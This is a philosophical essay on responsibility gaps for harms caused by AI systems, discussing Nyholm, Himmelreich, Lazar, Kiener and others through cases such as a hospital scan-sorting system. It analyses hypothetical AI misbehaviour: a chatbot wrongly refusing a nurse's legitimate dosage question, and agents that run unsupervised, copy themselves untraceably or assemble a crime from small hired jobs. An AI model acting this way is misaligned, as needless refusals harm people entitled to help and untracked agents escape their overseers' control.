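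de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a more serious difficulty. A car may serve its owner, who wants to go shopping, and its manufacturer, which determines how it gets there, although the two are not working with each other. One person may be able to stop the car while another updates it and a third is best placed to watch it. Nyholm's questions then point to different people, and the blame each deserves may add up to too little. Nyholm discusses the owner and the manufacturer himself and finds the case very difficult, but he thinks the difficulty is in deciding who is *most* responsible. That answers someone who says that nobody is responsible. It doesn't answer de Jong, who doubts that there will be enough blame to match the harm.

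The supervision also has to be real. Porter imagines a self-driving car that asks its passenger to take over too late for her to do so, and then hits a child. In the hospital case, no doctor saw the scans that the system cleared, so Nyholm would have to rely on the people who could have updated the system or switched it off. He also accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of advanced robots altogether.

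### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) grants the pessimists that responsibility requires control and that a commander might not control which targets an autonomous weapon attacks. He also uses a demanding definition of control, on which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't.

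Suppose she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. By this definition she controls the bombing. Now suppose she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. While out of radio contact, it finds and bombs a target. In slightly different circumstances it would have bombed something else, or nothing, so she does not control the bombing of this target. But she does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon is on patrol and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. She therefore controls a risk, because the weapon might bomb something if she gives the order and won't if she doesn't.

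Himmelreich argues that control over a risk is enough for responsibility. A killer who has two victims at his mercy starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He has no control over which victim dies, but he is plainly responsible for the death. Himmelreich thinks that a commander can likewise be responsible if her weapon mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

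The killer meant harm and the commander did not, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team must answer for taking the risk, and may owe an apology, even if the decision was not blameworthy.

One weakness is that the broader outcome is easy to control. A weapon on patrol will bomb either something or nothing, so the commander controls that outcome just by deciding whether to send it. The killer's machine, by contrast, was certain to kill somebody. A pessimist can agree that the commander is responsible for sending the weapon and still ask who is responsible for killing these soldiers.

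Himmelreich replies that we should not expect a separate answer to that question. We have a clear intuition that the commander is responsible for something, but a much less clear one about what it is. It could plausibly be the risk she took in giving the order. He also mentions other ways to avoid a gap. Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires control over outcomes, and others accept a weaker definition of control, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, on which the commander may control the bombing itself.

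The reply is convincing for answerability, which is mainly what Himmelreich is defending. He leaves open when a commander is also to blame, and how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk she took. He also restricts his claim to choices where deploying the weapon risks harm and not deploying it does not. The head of radiology faced a different kind of choice, because patients can also die of undetected cancers while they wait for a radiologist. The mountain rescue suggests that he could drop this restriction, since the climber would have died without the rescue.

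### Choices made before control is lost

In their 2025 Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a person can be responsible for a harm even if she no longer has control when it occurs. They think it is enough that she helped to cause the harm, made her own considered decision, and knew or should have known the relevant risks.

Their main example is a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure but drives anyway, has one, loses control of the car, and injures a cyclist. They consider her responsible. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car can't predict a particular accident, but they know what kinds of accident can happen. They should have considered that civilians could be killed or cyclists injured, even if they didn't.

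As with Dan's drinking, the example works best if the earlier choice was already reckless. Suppose instead that the driver's seizures stopped years ago and her doctor has told her she can safely drive. She still knows a seizure is possible, but most people would excuse her if one caused a crash. Someone who carefully chooses a well-tested AI system is more like this driver than a reckless one. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that a responsible person, in their sense, is only a candidate for punishment and need not be punished. But this helps only if punishing this driver would be fair, and it is hard to see why it would be.

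They also allow that technology can reduce responsibility. In one of their cases, a soldier approves a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, but the drone has identified the wrong person because of a manufacturing defect. They expect most people to find the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the victim with his own pistol. They conclude that a loss of control does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, but they accept that there may be one if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

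They add that a gap would matter less than people suppose. Holding someone responsible can help prevent the same harm from recurring, but a programmer may achieve this by repairing the system. It can also affirm the victim's worth, but so can a funeral. The funeral argument is weaker, because punishment, as they describe it, also marks what happened as a wrong. A funeral does not, since people also hold one for someone who died of old age. They could fairly answer that they never said a gap would always be harmless.

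### What remains when everyone was careful

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks those who believe in gaps to say when they occur, rather than trying to show that someone is always responsible. He describes an engineer who releases a vehicle that she cannot control or predict with any precision, having made no effort to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. Its autonomy does not excuse her negligence. She would be more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high, and even more clearly if she had wanted people to get hurt.

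A gap can therefore arise only where there was no malice, recklessness or negligence. Königs argues that for the machine's autonomy to create such a gap, some conduct must be blameless when an autonomous machine causes the harm but blameworthy when an ordinary machine does. He thinks nobody has properly described such conduct, though he does not deny that it could exist.

Others go further. Köhler treats the remaining cases as accidents, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) say in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either no one is to blame for a harm or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

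Champagne objects that if a machine truly makes its own decisions, the harm it does is not "due to" anyone's carelessness. For the same reason, he thinks Königs cannot reasonably expect the engineer to foresee and limit what the machine will do. But if she cannot limit the harm, that is a strong reason not to release the machine. Champagne himself says we can refuse to release such machines, or demand that the people who release them answer for it.

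A better reply for the pessimist is that Königs looks for the difference in the wrong place. Suppose that the developer and the hospital took every reasonable precaution, and the system still cleared a scan with a visible tumour. They behaved no differently from careful people whose ordinary machine breaks down. But this machine was doing a radiologist's job, and a radiologist who made the same mistake would have been to blame. Under the definition that Köhler proposed with Roughley and Sauer, there is a gap if it seems fitting to blame someone for the patient's death more than anyone deserves. Königs doesn't examine this possibility closely, because he assumes that a gap means no one is responsible at all.

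Defenders can respond that less blame is not always a loss. If a town replaces a careless crossing guard with reliable traffic lights, there are fewer occasions for blame, and nobody would call that a gap. Himmelreich's own definition of a gap also covers harms done by animals, and he hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves. The pessimist therefore needs a reason why the patient's death warrants blame even though everyone was careful. It is not enough that a radiologist would have been to blame, because the radiologist would have been careless and these people were not.

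In practice, much depends on what counts as careful. Königs admits that this is hard to say for a new and unpredictable technology, and he expects some people to get more blame than they deserve and others less. He may be right that this is a problem of finding out who is responsible, but his test will not settle many real cases until there are clearer standards of care.

### Delegating to a proxy

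Porter's thesis is about harms that people did not foresee despite taking care. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and that adapt to each resident's preferences. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too fast and too hard, causing him severe pain.

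Porter analyses such cases as delegation. On accounts of this kind, a principal who hands a task to a proxy answers for what the proxy does in carrying it out. Porter distinguishes two classes of principal and holds that they share the responsibility. In Tom's case, the first is the care home manager, who delegates the task on site, and the second is the people who earlier designed the robot, set its limits and approved it for this work.

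Her argument has two steps. First, she argues that the injury is attributable to the principals, meaning that it gives others a basis for judging them morally. Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual control and knowledge conditions, so the injury is attributable to them even though they did not control the robot's movement or know that it would happen. Second, she asks whether the principals are blameworthy. They are if they were negligent, if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk, or if they considered only the likelihood and severity of harm and left moral values out of the assessment. She describes her account as strict because it sets a low threshold for blame.

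The exception may look too convenient, because if it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control or foresee, it is not obvious why delegating the work should make it fair. A defender can reply that the principals controlled the choice to delegate and could consider its risks. Without the exception, people could escape responsibility for dangerous work by giving it to a machine.

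This is a good reason to examine the decision to delegate, but it does not guarantee that somebody is to blame. On Porter's account, Tom's injury is attributable to the manager and the developers, and they have to answer for it. But they do not deserve blame if they weighed the risks properly and the robots spare residents and staff many injuries.

### Hammers, employees and AI agents

The main objection to the tool view is that delegating a task to a machine can seem more like instructing an employee than using a hammer. A hammer does only what its user makes it do, whereas some systems receive a loosely stated goal and choose their own means. Suppose a shop manager asks an employee to collect a debt, and the employee, without any encouragement, beats up the customer. If the manager had no reason to expect violence, only the employee is to blame for the beating. Pessimists think that a machine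 that chooses its own means can relieve its user of blame in the same way, and that the machine is not to blame either.

Defenders can answer that the assistant's choice matters because the assistant is a responsible adult. If the manager had sent an attack dog, we would blame the manager for what followed, just as we would blame a commander who sends out child soldiers. In Köhler's terms, the assistant is a moral agent, while the AI system is only a minimal agent. A minimal agent cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot take any away from its user.

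This reply shows that the machine's choice of means is not enough to excuse the user, but it doesn't show that she is to blame. Her responsibility depends on what she could reasonably expect, whether her proxy is an assistant, a dog or a machine. Sending an attack dog to collect a debt is obviously a bad idea, but a user who asks a well-tested system to draft a polite reminder may be as blameless as the shop manager if the system does something bizarre instead.

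Loosely stated goals make it harder to know what a machine will do. The scan-sorting system can go wrong in two main ways, by clearing a scan that shows cancer or by sending a radiologist one that doesn't. An AI agent that can send emails, spend money and hire people can go wrong in far more ways than its user could list. By Himmelreich's definition, the user still controls the broad outcome that the agent does something, because she can decide not to start it. It is much less clear whether she meets the knowledge condition. Lauwaert and Oimann say that the kinds of accident a weapon or a car can cause are not unlimited, but this is less reassuring for an agent that can act in so many ways.

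Köhler's answer to unpredictability is still partly convincing here. If a user can't tell how an agent will pursue a goal, and the agent has the means to do serious harm, giving it the goal may be reckless. She could have stated the goal more precisely, withheld the bank account or insisted on approving each payment. This criticism is reasonable when a company gives an agent wide powers to save on staff, but less so when a customer follows the supplier's instructions and has no way to test the product. In the customer's case, the defenders have to argue that the developer is responsible. There is a separate dispute about how far developers and deployers are responsible because they know in general that errors will happen.

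Writing on AI agents has so far changed the pessimists' examples more than the defenders' arguments. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* appeared in 2025 but discusses weapons, self-driving cars, Sony's robot dog and software that assigns online work, not agents built on language models. Köhler and Nyholm wrote before such agents came into use, and both based their arguments on supervised systems. Nyholm expressly set aside machines that people cannot stop or update.

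Nyholm's and Köhler's accounts fit an agent well enough if its user watches it and can switch it off. If the agent keeps working after everyone has lost track of it, Nyholm's account does not fit, and Köhler's would apply only to the earlier decision to let it run unsupervised. Krook's example, in which an agent hires strangers whose small jobs add up to a crime, could involve either kind of agent. This change affects the arguments of Himmelreich and Porter less, because they depend on the decision to deploy a system rather than on continuing supervision.

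## Seth Lazar on assigning responsibility for power exercised through AI

Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, asks who gains power over other people through AI and what would make that power acceptable. He does not discuss responsibility gaps by name in his main papers on this subject. But some of his claims in them together suggest that people can in principle remain accountable for what AI systems decide, even when a particular decision was outside their control. This thesis is an inference from his work, and his arguments support some versions of it much better than others.

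### Power over other people

Lazar describes power as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) imagines that Alice wants Bob to reveal his company's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she damages his prospects. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she removes his option of keeping quiet and staying unharmed. If she shows him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society, she changes his beliefs and desires.

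People use AI systems to exercise power in all three ways. A change to a search engine's ranking can ruin a business. Meta put a boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world, Horizons, so users cannot grope one another's avatars. The companies that run recommendation systems influence what billions of people believe and want.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, focuses on what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social media, online markets, search engines and chatbots. When he says that such a system exercises power over its users, he usually means only that its designers or deployers exercise power through it. To this extent, his position is close to the view that machines are tools.

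### Who can change the system

Philosophers have long criticised the power of social structures, such as an economic system or a language, but they have struggled to say who is responsible for it. Such structures grow out of the actions of many people who don't coordinate and mostly don't intend the result. Lazar says it is therefore very hard to hold anyone in particular responsible for the structures' past effects or for putting things right.

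Algorithmic intermediaries can affect as many people as a social structure does. The investment firm BlackRock, for example, manages some $22 trillion of assets through a platform called Aladdin. But particular people run these systems and can change them quickly. Mark Zuckerberg could decide that Facebook's News Feed should spread less politically polarising material, whereas nobody can decide to change a social structure like the English language. Lazar calls algorithmic intermediaries "discrete actors" and concludes that responsibility for their effects can be allocated in a way that people can act on.

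This contrast is most useful for deciding who should fix a problem. Zuckerberg's power to change the feed makes him the right person to ask for a change, but it does not mean he foresaw or controlled what the feed did last year. Lazar says the social effects of these systems often differ from what their designers intended.

The actors are also less discrete than the phrase suggests. Strictly, Lazar counts all the companies and products between two people as a single intermediary, and he accepts that there are usually many of them. In an article also called *Mind the gap*, Trystan Goetze traces the problem of responsibility partly to the causal distance between designers and outcomes, and partly to the way large teams dilute each member's agency. Lazar could rightly reply that a company with a thousand engineers is still far easier to identify and give orders to than the speakers of a language,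 but this leaves open how to divide responsibility among the engineers, which is the problem of many hands.

Lazar does not count every AI system as an intermediary. He excludes, for example, the predictions judges consult when deciding on bail. The hospital's scan-sorting system is a borderline case because it determines which patients' scans reach a doctor but carries no messages between doctor and patient. His reasoning still applies to it, because the hospital could have switched it off or required a doctor to check its output.

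### When the system itself exercises power

Lazar also comes closer to Matthias by conceding that an AI system *itself* exercises power when its decisions materially affect people and its designers and deployers could not foresee and control those decisions. A system that only applies its programmers' rules is a tool, but one that acts on what it has learned, at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control, may have power of its own. The company behind it can exercise power through the system at the same time.

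Lazar's example is how companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, particularly Anthropic's method for its model Claude. The company first trains a model to follow instructions. One copy of the model then writes two answers to each prompt in a very large set, and another copy judges which answer better fits a written principle. The company uses these judgements to build a separate model that scores answers, then trains the original to produce answers that score well.

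Anthropic calls its list of principles a constitution. The first version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and included instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Many of the principles overlapped or conflicted, and Anthropic did not rank them. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, adds that the model learned them one at a time and that nobody explicitly trained it to weigh them against each other. This left much of the interpretation to the model.

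Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much of a certain drug is dangerous. The developer's principles favour both helping people and preventing harm. The model treats the question as if it might come from a poisoner and refuses to answer, and a patient then receives too much of the drug. In Lazar's terms, the model has removed one of the nurse's options by applying the principles in a way that nobody at the company chose.

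Lazar insists that having power does not make a language model morally responsible. When officials apply a vague standard, we can make sure that they are authorised and trustworthy, and hold them individually to account if they abuse their discretion. He says a language model "cannot be held to account" in this way.

This supports much of the pessimists' case. A human adviser who unreasonably refused to help the nurse would normally be responsible for refusing. The model cannot be responsible, and the developer did not foresee or control this refusal. By Himmelreich's definition, this leaves a responsibility gap unless the developer or someone else is responsible on other grounds.

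Even when a system meets Lazar's test for having power of its own, people may still have some relevant control. The developer chose the principles, decided how much to test the model, and could have retrained it when complaints came in. As Himmelreich argued about commanders, people can control a risk without controlling the particular outcome.

### Tracing a decision back to people

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, presented in 2022 and published in 2024, Lazar asks what people who govern others owe them. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. Even when it produces good results, he argues, governing is justified only if the right people do it and follow proper procedures. Citizens must also be able to find out whether both conditions are met.

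Lazar imagines a town that deputises a hundred residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them, but nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter you did not drop. She can't show that she is a constable, and nobody else can confirm it. Lazar thinks the town tried to give her authority but failed.

Computer systems can make this kind of check very difficult. Companies keep many of them secret, most have too many parts for any one person to understand, and even experts cannot fully interpret what a machine learning model has learned. Lazar warns that this complexity makes it easy to hide human responsibility. The risk is greatest with machine learning, because developers use it to find patterns they could not anticipate. An official can then claim that a bad result came from the system.

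Lazar's remedy has two parts. Accountability requires causal explanations that show what each human decision-maker contributed to the outcome. Proper authority requires an audit trail that shows who made a decision, who authorised that person to make it, and so on back to the public. The trail may have a break. For example, governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to platforms, which protect themselves from liability by removing too much material. In Lazar's view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

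Lazar does not think any of this requires a detailed technical account of the model. He cites Robodebt, an Australian system that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. The important discovery there was that the system used an income-averaging rule it should never have applied. He gives a similar answer to the objection that we never really know why people decide as they do. An institution can say what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used and whether they had the authority to decide, without examining anyone's private motives.

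In the hospital case, the trail would lead to the people who approved the system, let it keep learning, and decided that no doctor would look at the scans it cleared. But it would not show the family why the system cleared this scan. Clatterbuck and colleagues set a higher standard, that accountability must come from agents who understand why an AI system acted. By that standard, perhaps nobody at the hospital could be accountable for the death. Lazar's standard is easier to meet because he mainly wants decision systems explained as a whole, and because he thinks the explanations are owed first to the political community. The family may reasonably feel that such explanations don't answer their question.

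He also accepts that opacity is easier to tolerate in medicine than elsewhere. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests align with theirs. Judges have much less reason to trust predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. If they keep the defendant in jail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

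If an audit trail leads only to people who acted carefully, it shows who should explain themselves but gives no reason to blame them.

### Responsibility for what a designer makes possible

The claim that designers are responsible for decisions they could not foresee or control needs a justification. Lazar comes closest to giving one in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, where he says that designers "must take responsibility for what people do" through their systems because they have given people the means to do it.

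Lazar compares platforms with the law. In ordinary life, people can do most things unless a law forbids them, so a government can permit something just by leaving it alone. On a platform, people can do only what the software makes possible. A designer who permits something therefore contributes to it, and Lazar thinks this implicates her more deeply than failing to prevent it would. Even if she made a harmful use possible by accident, leaving it available once she knows about it and could disable it amounts to enabling it intentionally.

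Lazar is writing here about what users do, such as harassing one another or generating harmful images, but his argument seems to extend to what the system does. If a designer cannot disclaim responsibility for a harm that a free and responsible user chose to inflict, it is hard to see how she could disclaim responsibility for a harm caused by her own system, which is not responsible for anything. Lazar does not take this step himself, but it would make designers responsible without requiring them to control each decision.

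Lazar's argument works well for familiar harms but much less well for surprising ones, because it depends on what the company knows. A company that has read thousands of complaints about unreasonable refusals and changes nothing is knowingly enabling those refusals, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for the next one. The company is in a different position the first time its model fails in a way nobody had imagined, which is the kind of failure that worried Matthias.

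Enabling is also a matter of degree. A telephone company makes telephone fraud possible, but few people would blame it for each fraud. Lazar claims only that, other things being equal, enabling something implicates a person more than allowing it does. This doesn't settle whether she is implicated enough to deserve blame. He acknowledges that the argument relies on a moral difference between doing and allowing. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, would reject that difference and ask only whether the designer could have prevented the harm.

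### Blame or a duty to govern

When Lazar writes of "taking responsibility" for a platform, he can mean accepting blame for what has already happened there or taking charge of it from now on. He says that the leading AI companies cannot escape responsibility for what people do with their models, and his examples are of companies training the models to prevent harm, which fits the second reading. But he also says that platforms cannot excuse toxic outcomes by pointing to their users' choices, because the platforms knowingly made the behaviour possible, and this seems to fit the first reading much better.

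Most of Lazar's theory supports a duty to govern well. He uses "accountability" chiefly to mean that the public can challenge and eventually replace the people who hold power. This need not involve blame, since voters can remove a minister over a failure she could not have prevented. He says that people who democratically authorise a government "to some degree, indemnify" it against mistakes it makes while following proper procedures. A public authority could therefore run an AI system legitimately, harm someone through an honest mistake, and deserve little or no blame.

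Conversely, Lazar objects to some uses of power that may have harmed nobody. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Lazar often finds its rulings reasonable, but he denies that it has the authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. He also argues in *Frontier AI Ethics* that if a company governs its users through a model that makes trade-offs inscrutably, its power is on the face of it illegitimate. He is criticizing how the company governs, so the objection applies whether or not a particular refusal does any harm.

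If AI companies wrong people simply by governing them without authorisation, then releasing the model was already wrong. Responsibility for the harm can perhaps derive from that earlier wrong, as Dan's does from getting drunk, but only if the wrong is connected to the harm in the right way. A careful driver without a licence may be wrong to be on the road, but she is not to blame for hitting a child no driver could have avoided. Likewise, the nurse's chatbot might have refused in the same way even if a democratically authorised body had trained it.

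Lazar's argument therefore supports the weakest version of the claim that people can remain fully accountable, which is that someone can answer for everything an AI system does. It does not establish that someone is to blame for every wrongful harm, or that the blame will be proportionate to the damage.

Lazar says that relations between a person and a bot can "thus far" be reduced to relations between people, but that generative AI may change this. In *Automatic Authorities* he expects power to pass increasingly to the systems themselves if society comes to rely on vast, inscrutable models, and he doesn't promise that human responsibility will keep up. He questions whether anyone should build such powerful systems if they cannot meet standards of legitimacy, and whether the companies trying to build them have any democratic authority to do so. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous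 weapons.

### AI agents without a trail

AI agents already make it hard to trace responsibility. An agent can create further agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that nobody currently has to register them or record the legal authority under which each one acts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how agents can set off one another's behaviour, so that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and becomes hard to attribute. It adds that today's agents lack verifiable identities and reliable ways to authenticate the people they deal with. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

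These problems look at least partly fixable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law needs a way to connect each agent's actions to particular people, and compares this with banks' identity checks on their customers. Lazar has also worked on the problem with Alan Chan, Elija Perrier and others. Their paper, introduced in MINT Lab's *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, discusses shared systems and protocols outside the agents that would shape how they interact with the world and each other, somewhat as HTTPS does for websites.

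If such records are possible, their absence does not refute the claim that people can in principle be accountable. We can also criticise a company that releases agents able to make untraceable copies of themselves, because it has chosen to make its own responsibility harder to establish. But a register only shows who owned the agent, and the owner may not be to blame if the agent's twentieth copy does something the owner had no reason to expect.

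## The case that people must answer for AI harms without being at fault

An owner or developer who is not to blame for a harm may still owe something to the people who suffered it. Several philosophers regard this obligation as a form of moral responsibility. They can agree with the pessimists that everyone involved in an AI accident was careful and still hold that someone is responsible for it.

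### Strict moral answerability

Their usual example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but Williams observed that he still has a special relation to the death. We expect him to feel a regret that a bystander would not.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that the driver is also responsible for the death, in the sense that he has to answer for it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The driver qualifies because everyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people. He is answerable even though he did everything this obligation required.

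Kiener borrows the word "strict" from law. Strict liability can cost a careful person money, but Kiener's driver escapes blame by showing that he took care. The child's parents may still ask him to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, and he can't refuse. His answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and failed, and sometimes an apology is enough. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear it from him even if they already know all the facts.

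Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgment. He denies that the driver is answerable, because the driver neither approves of hitting pedestrians nor has any reason to drive differently in future.

Kiener's argument starts with a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. Someone who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Kiener extends this to obligations to guard against harm. The driver took every precaution but still failed to prevent the death, so he too must do the next best thing. Kiener argues that it would clearly be wrong for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, because this would disrespect the family and hurt them further. By answering to them, he accepts that the accident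 has given them a claim on him. Kiener concludes that answering is at least part of the next best thing. He offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

The inference from the beach example to the lorry example is doubtful. The parent didn't do something there was reason to do, but the driver took care, and if care was all he owed, he did everything he owed. The example of the dismissive driver is more persuasive, but a neighbour who shrugged at the child's death would also be callous, and the neighbour isn't responsible for it. Kiener's best reply is that the child's parents could hope for sympathy from the neighbour but could demand an account only from the driver.

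### Too many people to ask

A self-driving lorry has no driver, but many people satisfy Kiener's two conditions. He imagines a car with software that speeds it up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds the engineer and the owner answerable for it, along with any testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and executives who contributed. They all have a general obligation to guard against the harms such a car may do, and more specific obligations that depend on their jobs.

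People who played a larger part in the crash may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, but answerability does not come in degrees. Working on the car is not enough to make someone answerable. Suppose the engineer also designed a backup system with a defect that would have caused the same crash if something else had not caused it first. That defect does not make her answerable for the crash.

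So Kiener finds many people responsible where others see a gap. In the hospital case, the head of radiology contributed to the patient's death by approving the system, and it was her job to guard against missed cancers. Much the same applies to the developer's engineers and testers, and to whoever decided that no doctor would look at the cleared scans. Each owes the family an account of what they did and what precautions they took. Kiener doesn't require a detailed technical explanation, so none of them has to explain why the system cleared this scan.

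Kiener's conditions may make too many people answerable. Suppose a doctor correctly recorded another patient's biopsy as harmless, and this record helped lead the sorting system to clear the scan of the patient who died. The doctor contributed to the death and had a professional obligation to guard against missed cancers, but it would be odd if he had to answer to the family for recording a result correctly. Kiener could say that the doctor owes the family very little, or count only the obligations people have in building or using the system.

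Kiener himself says the abundance creates a dilemma. There are too many answerable people to hold them all answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Unlike a gap, he says, an abundance gives us the answerable people we want, but "we cannot use what we have".

He overstates the injustice. By his own account, victims may fairly approach the people with the greatest responsibility first, so it would not be arbitrary for the family to start with the head of radiology instead of a junior tester. The dilemma is more serious when several people played roughly equal parts. Kiener suggests that one of them could then volunteer, so the family could ask her their questions without treating her unjustly.

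### Making oneself responsible

The idea that people can volunteer for responsibility owes much to David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), which distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. A person is responsible for her own actions whether she likes it or not. She can't make herself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too remote from anything she does. What Enoch calls penumbral agency falls between these cases. It includes the actions of her young children, the actions of her country, and the consequences of her own actions that she doesn't control. She is not responsible for these things, but she can become responsible by an act of will, and sometimes she has a moral duty to do so.

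Enoch's lorry driver is therefore not responsible for the child's death, but he ought to make himself responsible. This has an advantage over Kiener's account. If two drivers are equally careful and only one hits a child, it seems unfair for luck to make that driver responsible for the death. Enoch can say that neither driver is responsible at first, but that the one who hit the child has acquired a duty to take responsibility, as people often acquire duties through bad luck.

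The disadvantage is that if the driver walks away, Enoch has to say that the driver never owed the parents an apology, only that he should have put himself in the position of owing them one. The parents would surely think he had owed it to them all along. Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, presses a similar objection with the example of a blameless father whose teenage daughter injures several people in a robbery. Goetze tests whether the father already has obligations to the victims by asking what we would hold against him if he ignored them. We could object that he failed to take on a duty, or simply that he failed to help put things right, and the second complaint seems much more natural. Goetze accepts that Enoch's account may still be right about people with a weaker connection to the harm.

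Before he argued for abundance, Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumed that AI creates responsibility gaps and asked whether someone could close one just by declaring herself responsible. He compares this with promising. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener thinks that people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being *owed* an answer, which they can then insist on or waive. The hospital would not satisfy this interest by sending the patient's family an explanation purely out of kindness, but the head of radiology would satisfy it by declaring herself answerable, because the family would then have a right to an explanation.

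Only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way. Kiener adds that their declaration is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more important their contribution. The head of radiology was probably closer to the patient's death, but an engineer at the developer may have contributed more to the error. Either could take responsibility before the system goes into use or after the death.

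One objection is that nobody may use this power, since it is optional. Kiener replies that using it can be a duty if the harm is severe and no one else can meaningfully step in, and that an institution could make accepting answerability a condition of certain posts. In his later paper, he also addresses the more basic worry that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If the volunteer was answerable from the start, she only permits others to single her out, which is a more modest and plausible claim than that she creates responsibility.

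### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens want people to be able to take on blame and punishment as well. Under their "blank check" proposal, a general or president would accept, as a condition of office, the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do in war. They compare this with a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when she played no causal part in it. They think the arrangement is fair because the general or president agrees to it freely. It also gives that person a strong reason to make sure the weapons work properly. They add that the army shouldn't use the weapons if nobody will accept the blame.

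Kiener objects that blame implies fault, and that agreeing to take the blame doesn't put someone at fault. Suppose the hospital's chief executive had agreed in advance to take the blame for everything the sorting system did. If she was careless in allowing its use, she is to blame anyway, so there was no gap for her agreement to close. Otherwise, blaming her is a mistake, even though she agreed to it. Kiener says the same of criminal punishment, which also condemns the person punished.

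He also questions how much her consent is worth. If acceptance comes with the job, she agrees once, in advance, to bear the consequences of harms she can't foresee. The arrangement would be fairer if she could refuse in particular cases, but then the responsibility gap might remain.

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, reply that an indirect kind of fault is enough if the person consents to it. The robot would not have run if she had not vouched for it. She could not have known it would cause harm, but she knew it might, and they suggest that releasing it could be reckless. This reply faces Kiener's dilemma again. If switching the robot on was reckless, she is to blame whether or not she vouched for it. If the risk was reasonable, it is hard to see how vouching for the robot made her blameworthy.

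The agreement could still be useful, because the family would know whom to approach and the executive would have a reason to demand more tests before the system went live. Neither benefit requires punishing an innocent person.

Champagne and Tonkens also reject Kiener's suggestion that people can take responsibility after the harm. They call such volunteers martyrs, and compare them to a film star who asks to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. Volunteers also come forward too late to prevent the harm, and there may be no volunteer. These are good reasons not to punish volunteers, but much weaker reasons to stop an engineer from explaining and apologising to a bereaved family. Kiener also already excludes people who, like the film star, had no part in the harm.

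In the hospital case, their proposal would give the family someone to hold responsible only if that person had accepted the role beforehand. The proposal may not apply to the sorting system at all, since they mean it only for machines that are autonomous in Champagne's strict sense.

### Engineers and parents

Goetze's *Mind the gap* finds this duty in ordinary life. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they did not understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, which means that one person has to take responsibility for what another person, an animal or a machine has done.

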